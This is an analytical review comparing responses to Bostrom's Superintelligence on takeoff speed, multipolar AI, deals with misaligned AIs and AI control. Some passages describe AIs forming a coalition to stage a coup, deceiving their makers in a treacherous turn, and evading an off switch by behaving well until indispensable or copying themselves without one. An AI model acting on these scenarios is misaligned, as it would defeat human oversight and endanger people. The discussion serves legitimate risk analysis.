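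In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals discover 100 ideas a year, they are a year behind. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the same 100 ideas put them only about five weeks behind. He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the leader's ideas come from public research, which advances both projects, the gap in time shrinks greatly.

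This correction supports McCluskey's inference, as long as many groups share in the progress. Kokotajlo still thought one corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also noted that small groups often gain control of large ones. A company, or the AIs inside it, might take over a government by lobbying rather than by force.

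A lead can also grow without any AI improving itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies and tracked the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Wide use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. In thousands of simulations under very different assumptions, imitation sometimes eroded the early lead, and sometimes a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. A follower gained much more from its effort by acting while the gap was small than by waiting.

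The leader in Sytsma's model is a whole economy, which might contain many companies and many AIs, so its dominance falls short of a singleton. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably. The model still weakens the step from "slow" to "close", because a self-reinforcing lead has plenty of time to grow over ten years.

AIs that start as equals might also join together, a possibility Bostrom discusses in his eleventh chapter, on worlds with several powerful AIs. The Productivity Readers blog's summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), lists two ways such a world could still become a singleton. A later breakthrough might give one AI a decisive advantage, or the AIs might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. The investor Ian Hogarth, in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, highlights the related point that digital agents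 may be able to deal with one another more easily than people can, which would let firms or nations of machines grow much larger than human ones.

McCluskey considered a "weakly coordinated singleton", formed by several independently designed AGIs, more likely than Bostrom did. He never defined the phrase, but he described a world in which competition might still drive out human traits and many people might lack the resources to survive. Presumably the AGIs would share enough authority to settle the largest questions, such as war, but would leave most economic competition alone. So he doubted that one project would win a race, but was much more open to the world ending up with one final authority.

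### Bargaining with many AIs

McCluskey found it strange that Bostrom seemed to doubt people could do much about the risks once several AGIs became superhuman. He wanted writers on AI risk to study whether people can affect the chance that several AGIs merge into a singleton, and how those AGIs would treat weaker minds. He also asked how humans could bargain for a place to live among AGIs with unfriendly values. Giving an AGI good values seemed to him almost as desirable in a world with many of them as in a world with one. Paul, the commenter who had defended the use of oracles, replied that most of the problems in the book remain relevant with many AGIs. Although he thought a singleton was not very likely, he had little trouble finding common ground with Bostrom.

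Work on these questions is still early. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) is the first in a planned series on how far humanity or human values could survive among many powerful AIs, and its author warns that all of it is highly speculative.

McCluskey argued that a singleton can create extinction risks of its own. He was responding to a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* by Torres, who wanted a friendly AI to rule the world because individuals may soon have weapons capable of causing human extinction. McCluskey doubted that a real singleton would be as wise and stable as Torres imagined. He also criticized a chapter by Bekdash, who proposed a global law that would limit each AI's influence and require diversity among AIs. McCluskey objected that such a law would work only if the authorities could stop illegal AIs that had already had a good deal of time to enhance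 themselves.

By October 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had also convinced McCluskey that he had been "thoughtlessly overconfident" about making deals with AIs, as he wrote in *IABIED*. They argue that evolution could more easily produce people with a general distaste for cheating than people who keep promises only when their long-term reputation is at stake. An AI has a different origin, so it need not share that distaste.

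McCluskey disputed the reasoning because he thought human honour was mostly cultural, and that an AI was more likely to pick up culture from its training data than anything genetic. But an AI dealing with much weaker humans would be in a new situation, where that honour might not apply. This left him "mildly pessimistic" overall. He thought the pessimistic view was probably right if one AI had a decisive advantage, but rather unlikely to be right in a highly multipolar world where each AI had to trade with many different others.

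The need to trade gives an AI a reason to be honest with the partners it values most. This protects humans only if other AIs see a broken promise to humans as a warning that they might be treated the same way. States have often broken treaties with small nations while keeping those with great powers, and have continued to trade.

McCluskey had further doubts in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal to slow AI research and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, delay superintelligence until 2040. One of its fallback measures is to make deals with misaligned AIs. In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), McCluskey largely endorsed the plan, but asked why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word, and whether they would have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything. Plan A forecasts reliable lie detectors for AIs by 2037, and McCluskey gave roughly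 a 70% chance that lie detection would work as hoped in time.

### Finding the project that matters

A government that wanted to stop one AGI project from getting too far ahead would need to know who was working on AGI. Bostrom thought a government could fairly easily identify most of the talented people in the field, provided they had been interested in AGI for years. McCluskey was less optimistic, citing Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web while the "leading" researchers in hypertext (text with links) barely noticed him. If AGI turned out to need only modest new insights, its inventor could be just as obscure. Many people also mistakenly think they are making progress on AGI, which makes the competent ones harder to spot.

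So far, frontier AI has come from large companies, not from an individual like Tim Berners-Lee, and they have built it in data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. In *State of AI in 2026*, Lyall reports that the AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka think clever ideas now spread quickly, and that computing power, budgets and organisation decide who is ahead. If they are right, the serious competitors are easy to identify, although outsiders may still not know what those companies are doing internally.

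In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), McCluskey treated hardware as the crux. He wrote that if he knew AI required expensive hardware, he might be confident that large and fairly cautious institutions would build the first human-level systems. But Drexler's estimate that supercomputers already had about as much raw computing power as a human brain made him worry that many more groups could build them.

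The Berners-Lee problem could still arise later, because the computing power needed to match an existing model keeps falling. Plan A would have companies publish all their algorithms, so that none would gain by racing to find better ones. McCluskey called this a great goal, provided governments could suppress covert projects, but said he felt "more nervous" about whether they could. The plan's reassurances depend on guesses about how much computing power a covert project would need. Published algorithms would presumably also help anyone working in secret.

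### Brain emulation

McCluskey did not regard a future with many whole brain emulations as a real alternative to the book's other scenarios, because he expected more cleverly designed AGIs to replace the emulations eventually. The emulations' human-like motives did not reassure him either, given how human conquerors have behaved. He thought the main advantage of a superintelligence based on a human mind was that it would be less likely to improve itself fast enough to gain a large lead. For the same reason, a design better suited to self-improvement would probably overtake it.

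In one diagram, Bostrom compares the risk of developing AGI first with the risk of developing emulation first. Humanity goes through one dangerous transition if AGI comes first and two if emulation does, although the second may be safer in a world that already has emulations. As an invented example, AGI might carry a 30% risk if it comes first and a 20% risk if it follows emulation. If we simply add the risks, starting with emulation is safer only when emulation itself carries less than a 10% risk.

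McCluskey was suspicious of the diagram's implication that emulation and AGI carry comparable risks, and he looked for something that could justify it. He considered neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular person, but doubted that engineers could easily extract the intelligence without also getting something close to human behaviour. He had some concerns about uploaded chimpanzees, which Bostrom does not mention. He also considered that competition between emulations might drive out human traits, but thought that if people can still influence which technology comes first, the two would probably arrive too close together for this to have much effect. Many humans might also lack the resources to survive, which he found frightening but far less bad than extinction.

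Bostrom also held that developing AGI first would eliminate the risks of emulation. McCluskey disagreed, because a weakly coordinated singleton might do nothing about competition or poverty. This objection is fair, but it also limits his own reassurance about competition, because the short gap between the two technologies helps only if the AGIs that follow stop the competition.

Paul thought emulations could become much stranger than McCluskey expected. He argued that brains tolerate a lot of interference and evolution has improved them fairly quickly, so a brute-force search could accumulate small improvements that might not preserve human values. He also gave a chance of "certainly not much less than 50-50" that people would soon learn from working emulations how to design useful non-human algorithms.

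McCluskey answered with evidence from injuries and drugs. Brain damage rarely makes people seem inhuman unless it also impairs their ability to communicate. The few drugs that raise productivity, such as caffeine and modafinil, hardly change personality, and drugs that change it more tend to make people less productive. He concluded that human brains are near a local optimum, where small changes mostly make things worse, and that improvements to emulations would therefore tend to be things like greater speed, which would not change their values.

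Paul replied that someone who could experiment until they found an improvement, and then repeat this dozens of times, would end up relatively far from human. He cared about what these minds would do in the long term if they acquired resources. He thought indoctrination and selection could also change the motives of emulations much faster than those of people, although this drift would probably not be very hard to avoid. McCluskey responded that indoctrination mainly changes which tribe people belong to and doesn't make them less human.

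The evidence from drugs is weak here because a drug affects the whole brain crudely, while an emulation's owner could edit it precisely and discard every failure. McCluskey also conceded that tribal loyalty has important effects on what people would do with far more resources. By Paul's standard, that is a change in values, even if the emulation still seems perfectly human.

### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

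*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described how AI could reach superintelligent abilities without a single agent in charge. In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many systems each perform a bounded task, and one of the tasks is developing new services. Since AI research is made up of such tasks, AI tools could help produce better AI tools, and progress could accelerate without any system rewriting itself.

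In *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey compared this with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler had first imagined tiny machines that copied themselves. After people worried that these might multiply out of control, he recommended factories that could help make better factories, although no single machine could reproduce itself.

Drexler also disputed the assumption that a group of powerful AIs would act as one. A user who does not trust one AI can consult its competitor, or have one AI criticise another's proposal. Some services can be fixed functions, which cannot collude because they cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purposes. This partly answers McCluskey's question about whether people can influence a merger, since designers can act in advance.

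McCluskey tested the idea on curing cancer. Under Drexler's approach, people would use AI to break the task into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that this would delay the cure by between hours and months compared with an agent that did everything itself. He thought most people would accept that delay, but he found the example "close enough to be unsettling" because a longer delay could tempt someone to build the agent.

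He thought one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis was its assumption that fairly responsible organisations would build these services well before anyone else could build an equally powerful AI. A company like Google might be satisfied with the services, while a poorly funded startup or a lone hacker might gamble on an agent. Overall, he was about 50% confident that CAIS, with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

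He also wrote that if developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete, this would be a warning sign that the risks were high and that something was wrong with Drexler's model. It is hard to say whether this has happened. Companies now sell general-purpose agents that work on long tasks, but a long task can still have a narrow goal, and McCluskey recognised that the distinction gets complicated once software has a memory. In 2025 he still believed that companies could make AI much better at prediction without making it much better at steering events, and observed that much of the progress in steering had come from deliberate efforts to produce it.

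### AI on both sides

A dangerous AI agent may have to fight other AIs. McCluskey made this point in his 2025 criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares, who he thought wrote as if "any human" and "humanity collectively" were interchangeable. He argued that by the time AI could outmatch the humanity of 2025, people would have defences built with AI smarter than any one person. He expected "a close call as to whether defenses improve fast enough". He also saw a better than 50% chance that some alarming event would significantly change AI policy in time, but would have put it at about 5% if he had believed in a very sudden takeoff.

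McCluskey's argument requires the defending AIs to stay on the human side. Kokotajlo, in a comment under his own review, described powerful AIs forming a coalition and launching something like a coup. McCluskey also compared AI safety to building an army that won't stage a coup. He thought tests can give moderately promising evidence that soldiers will usually obey, but the major problem is verifying that their training will hold in situations unlike those it covered. If several companies train their AIs in similar ways, the same weakness could affect all the defenders at once.

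The AI race in 2026 looks more like the world McCluskey expected than one with a runaway leader. Ideas spread quickly, as Lambert and Raschka describe, so it is hard for any company to stay far ahead through better ideas alone. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued in 2026 that the AI industry may become more multipolar and fragmented, which would make it harder for one or two actors to dominate.

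Yet a six-month gap between companies is compatible with every row of the table above. As long as people do most of the research, they spread ideas between companies when they change jobs. AIs doing research inside one company would not change jobs, and a company with more computing power could run more of them. Market competition today is also weak evidence of which company would first have an AI that could do most of the work of improving itself.

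McCluskey was not sure that even a treaty would keep the race balanced. Plan A proposed slowing progress and making companies share their research, and seemed rather confident that this would produce a multipolar world. McCluskey put the chance at about 70%. Tom Davidson warned that the plan lets countries accumulate a great deal of computing power, so if the agreement collapsed, the race to superintelligence could be much faster than if nobody had signed it. McCluskey replied that people would know more by then about how to align AI, and that humans and AIs would both have some influence over the speed.

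## How other reviewers judged the book

McCluskey agreed with Bostrom about the goals of AI but disagreed about speed. Other reviewers accepted different parts of Bostrom's argument. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage accepted most of it. Ben Goertzel, who works on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, agreed that superintelligence was probably coming, but in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) he accused Bostrom of exaggerating the danger. The New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis was the most sceptical. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he called the first three chapters the best survey of their subject he had seen but found serious flaws in most of the rest. Robin Hanson, whose work on growth McCluskey used, responded to the book on 24 July 2014, four days before McCluskey's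 review.

### Whether intelligence leaves goals open

Brundage accepted the orthogonality thesis. He imagined someone as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard, which is implausible for a human but not contradictory. The designers of an AI choose its motivations, so they can combine knowledge, reasoning and goals in ways that never occur in people.

Goertzel thought the thesis might be true in principle but did not matter much. He wrote that thermodynamics also allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He wanted to know which goals very smart minds are likely to have in practice. He argued that the first AGIs will not be a random draw from all possible minds, because people will build and teach them.

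This is a good objection to anyone who treats the thesis as a forecast, though Bostrom's version is only about which minds are possible. In 2025 McCluskey raised much the same question as Goertzel when he wrote that a low estimate of the probability of doom has to rest on an analysis of the goals AIs are likely to acquire in training. Goertzel did not supply that analysis, and he admitted that his optimism was an intuition he could not prove.

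Goertzel was also unimpressed by instrumental convergence. Bostrom claims that it holds for a "wide range" of goals, but Goertzel pointed out that this could mean 90% of them or 0.01%. He compared the thesis to a dog's assumption that all future super-dogs will care about meat, sex and running around in fields. He also argued that an AGI willing to build any kind of successor should outcompete one that insists on successors with its own identity and goals, because it has more designs to choose from.

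That argument is about which systems would spread, and it doesn't give any particular AI a reason to stop protecting its goals. An AI that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them from a successor that wants something else. It also isn't clear that people would be safer in a world run by whichever AIs were best at building powerful successors. McCluskey also came to think that Omohundro's original paper had treated AIs as too much like people, but he concluded more narrowly that Omohundro's argument applies to AIs with broad goals.

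### The chance of a fast takeoff

Hanson expected machines to eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task, but he doubted that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could outgrow everyone else within weeks. The rest of the world is already trying hard to improve software, and if better software makes it easier to write better software, the project's rivals benefit too. In a passage that Brundage quotes, Hanson describes intelligence as a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". His objection to one project pulling ahead is consistent with the whole world speeding up enormously.

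Brundage concluded that Bostrom "hardly settles the issue". Besides Hanson, he cited Katja Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology leads to faster progress. He also cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI research might one day reach a limit because the problems become exponentially more complex. Bengio thought such a limit might also explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than humans, are not superintelligent.

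Goertzel agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level AI and a world-transforming "singularity" would more likely last years than decades. He expected it to be much shorter than the 16 years predicted by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. A gap of years is also compatible with McCluskey's moderate takeoff. None of these reviewers argued that a takeoff within days was likely.

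Davis objected that Bostrom's equation treats intelligence as a single quantity. This may be the most damaging objection to the equation, and McCluskey did not address it. Bostrom would call the single quantity a simplification, but Davis thought the expectation of a fast takeoff depended on it. His example was Bostrom's claim that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a human. Even if that is true, getting from the village idiot to Einstein might take a long time, because researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

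The best reply makes the argument without using the word "intelligence". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) borrows such a version from the philosopher David Chalmers. If people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems can build still better programmers. Other reasoning abilities should also improve if they correlate with programming ability. Bostrom himself noted that an AI's abilities could be represented in many dimensions instead of one.

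*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that Bostrom's chapter would have been stronger with such a model. Its author still expected a fast takeoff unless all the abilities that matter for self-improvement got stuck. But one stuck ability can be enough to prevent one. Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 90 days of writing code and ten days of running experiments. If AI makes the coding a thousand times faster but the experiments take as long as before, the project still lasts just over ten days. Chalmers's version shows how self-improvement could start, but its speed depends on the slowest necessary part.

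### From intelligence to power

Davis also questioned whether a much more intelligent machine would be much more powerful. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis answered that the much larger increase over the earlier evolution of brains had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. He also doubted that speed would matter much, since a slow machine can do anything a fast one can if its owner is willing to wait.

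MIRI replies that people could not safely wait. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI concedes that some discoveries might first require a particle accelerator, in which case construction time would limit progress. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace reports a broader objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. If a project needs a year of thinking and a year of building, a millionfold speed-up in thinking cuts the first to about 32 seconds but shortens the whole project only by half.

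The Forum author imagined a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster. The author thought the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. Hanson expected the potion to leak. McCluskey expected the same if the takeoff was slow enough.

Goertzel had no doubt that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, and he accepted that it might differ from people as much as people differ from mice or bacteria. But he rejected the inference that an AI that does not care about humans would destroy them. He thought it might instead go somewhere else and leave people alone, and that people could no more predict what it would do than ants can predict what human settlers will do to their colonies. That uncertainty is a reason not to be sure of doom, but it offers people little reassurance.

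### Whether good values are easy to give

McCluskey praised the book for explaining how difficult it would be to control an AGI. Davis thought Bostrom was wrong about the difficulty, and that understanding ethics as people do today was "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that an AI good at manipulating people would need to know what they considered moral. Once it knew, he could not see what would be technically hard about making it behave accordingly.

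Davis proposed a minimum standard. Designers would choose a group of admirable people and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people would all be dead, so that the AI could not manipulate their opinions, and it could learn about them from their biographies. Davis admitted that this would be impossible until an AI understood a great deal, but he said the same of all Bostrom's solutions.

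The Forum author first considered a simpler rule, that an AI should do nothing it considers immoral, but noticed that the AI might still build a second AI with slightly weaker moral safeguards. Most people would probably not call that immoral, though some might call it foolish. Davis's proposal sounded better to the author, but somebody would still have to choose the right people, combine their opinions and work out what they would have thought of something like tiny robots that give morphine to suffering wild animals. Like Bostrom, MIRI distinguished between understanding what people want and wanting it too. Progress on ethics is also harder to check than progress on vision, because people disagree about the answers and an AI that gets them wrong may be just as powerful.

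Davis has turned out to be right about the first half of the problem, getting an AI to understand human concepts. MIRI expected programmers who wanted an AI to do what Gandhi would approve of to struggle with defining "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, but language models have since learned usable versions of such concepts. Davis offered least on the second half, getting an AI to act on what it understands, where he could not see a difficulty.

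McCluskey and Davis were closer on the question of an AI's morality. McCluskey liked the idea of an AI that does what people mean without a complete built-in morality. Davis did not want an AI to look for a deeper morality of its own, and wrote that he would feel safer with one guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. They reacted differently to Bostrom's more exotic proposals. In his *Book review* (2014), McCluskey mentioned without complaint the idea of telling an AGI to adopt the motivations of superintelligences built by other civilisations. Davis mocked the idea of persuading an AI that it might live in a simulation whose owners would punish it for misbehaving, which he considered a belief in God reworded for modern philosophers.

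Davis's own safeguard was an off switch that the AI could not reach or block, perhaps attached to a small grenade. The Forum author wrote that an AI could get around this by behaving well until the world's infrastructure depended on the AI, or until it had built a copy of itself without a switch.

### The value of work on control

Brundage thought Bostrom had thoroughly refuted the view that people can safely ignore the risks of superintelligence. Even if superintelligence was decades away, Brundage thought making it safe looked hard enough to justify starting research immediately. He was less happy with the chapters on strategy. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but Brundage found little in the book about which technologies these are or how to change their pace. Bostrom also wants AI projects to collaborate, and Brundage wanted to know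 how competing companies could be persuaded to invest in one another.

Goertzel objected to the book's politics. He quoted a passage where Bostrom suggests that the scientists on an international AGI project might have to be physically isolated from the rest of the world. Goertzel preferred open development, with many people contributing and several AGIs emerging in different places. He accepted that terrorists or dictators could copy open code, but thought they would progress more slowly than the wider research community. He also suggested testing AIs less intelligent than people for the treacherous turn, to find out when they start to deceive their makers. Bostrom had expected trial and error to play only a limited part in solving the control problem.

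Davis thought common-sense precautions were enough for the time being. Yet he did not object to rules that would stop AI research "far short of human intelligence", a more drastic measure than anything McCluskey proposed in his review. Five years later, Davis still doubted that the risk deserved dedicated work, according to Long (2019) in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*.

| Reviewer | Are goals open? | Is a fast takeoff likely? | Could one AI take control? | Is work on control worthwhile? |
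|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCluskey | Yes, by inference | Not within days | With a large enough lead | Yes, including for worlds with many AIs |
| Brundage | Yes | Unsettled | Possibly | Yes, but policy ideas are thin |
| Goertzel | Only in principle | Years, not decades | Possibly, but doom is not the default | Yes, if research stays open |
| Davis | Good values are easy to add | Not shown | Doubtful | Common sense is enough for now |
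| Hanson | Not discussed | Not for a single project | Very unlikely | Found much of the analysis thoughtful |

### What was distinctive about McCluskey's review

Like McCluskey, Hanson and Brundage took the risks of AI seriously but doubted that it would advance as fast as Bostrom described. Other reviewers also found Bostrom vague about probabilities. Davis noticed that Bostrom gave no figure for the chance of disaster and guessed from the tone that Bostrom thought it was at least a half. Goertzel complained that Bostrom kept moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification.

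McCluskey made his own estimate from records of compression, SAT solvers and intelligence tests, although he did this in "AGI Foom" and not in the review. Hanson's response to the book reasoned from the way people build software, and Brundage relied on other people's research. Hanson did use data elsewhere, in his work on the history of growth and later in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he cited research on innovation and academic citations to argue that progress rarely comes in big lumps. Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which is very hard to defend after the progress described earlier.

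Besides disagreeing about speed, McCluskey disputed Bostrom's claim that the pioneers of AI mostly did not contemplate machines more intelligent than people. He found it much more likely that they expected such machines and were either overconfident or fatalistic about the results. As evidence, he cited a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of those pioneers, made to *Life* magazine in 1970, that with luck the machines might keep people as pets.

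### The book's influence and how it has aged

In *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016), McCluskey tried to explain why concern about AI had become respectable so quickly. Two and a half years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on the risk of extinction from AI. At a 2016 conference, McCluskey had trouble telling a MIRI safety talk from one by a researcher with mainstream affiliations. He gave much of the credit for the change to Bostrom's book, which looked academic and neutral enough for people to cite comfortably. Similar arguments from Yudkowsky and MIRI had lacked that prestige. He gave a smaller share to MIRI's move toward mainstream machine learning.

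McCluskey was "mildly disappointed" by how little the book affected discussions among people who were already interested. Goertzel's review may explain why. He thought Yudkowsky had already published all of the book's big ideas, and that Bostrom's contribution was to present them with the rigour of an academic philosopher. The funding for AI safety research also fits McCluskey's account. Elon Musk, who recommended the book, gave $10 million, and Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it went to a centre led by Bostrom.

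Respectability did not help MIRI as much as McCluskey had expected. MIRI received a large grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, but donations from its usual supporters stagnated. He suspected that people had given more readily when they saw two opposing tribes, one worried about AI and one promoting it. He worried that such giving rewards charities for picking enemies instead of working on neglected problems. This worry was partly why he made a modest donation to MIRI, his first since 2009.

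Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits the book more than any other with making AI safety a serious concern, but doubts that enough would go wrong for the predicted catastrophe to happen.

The blogger Terence Eden checked some of the book's predictions in 2026 and, in *Book Review*, counted Bostrom's remarks on the board game Go as a success. Bostrom had noted that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the human champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached that level in 2016, so the forecast was right about the result but several years too slow. Bostrom made it by extending a software trend, an outside view of the kind McCluskey wanted him to use more.

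Eden also thinks Bostrom was wrong to expect that an AI able to understand language as well as an adult would either already match people at everything else or be "a very short step" from doing so. But language models could handle ordinary requests several years before they could work on long tasks by themselves. That gap has been closing quickly, but while it lasted people could use and study AI that understood them and was still far from superintelligent.
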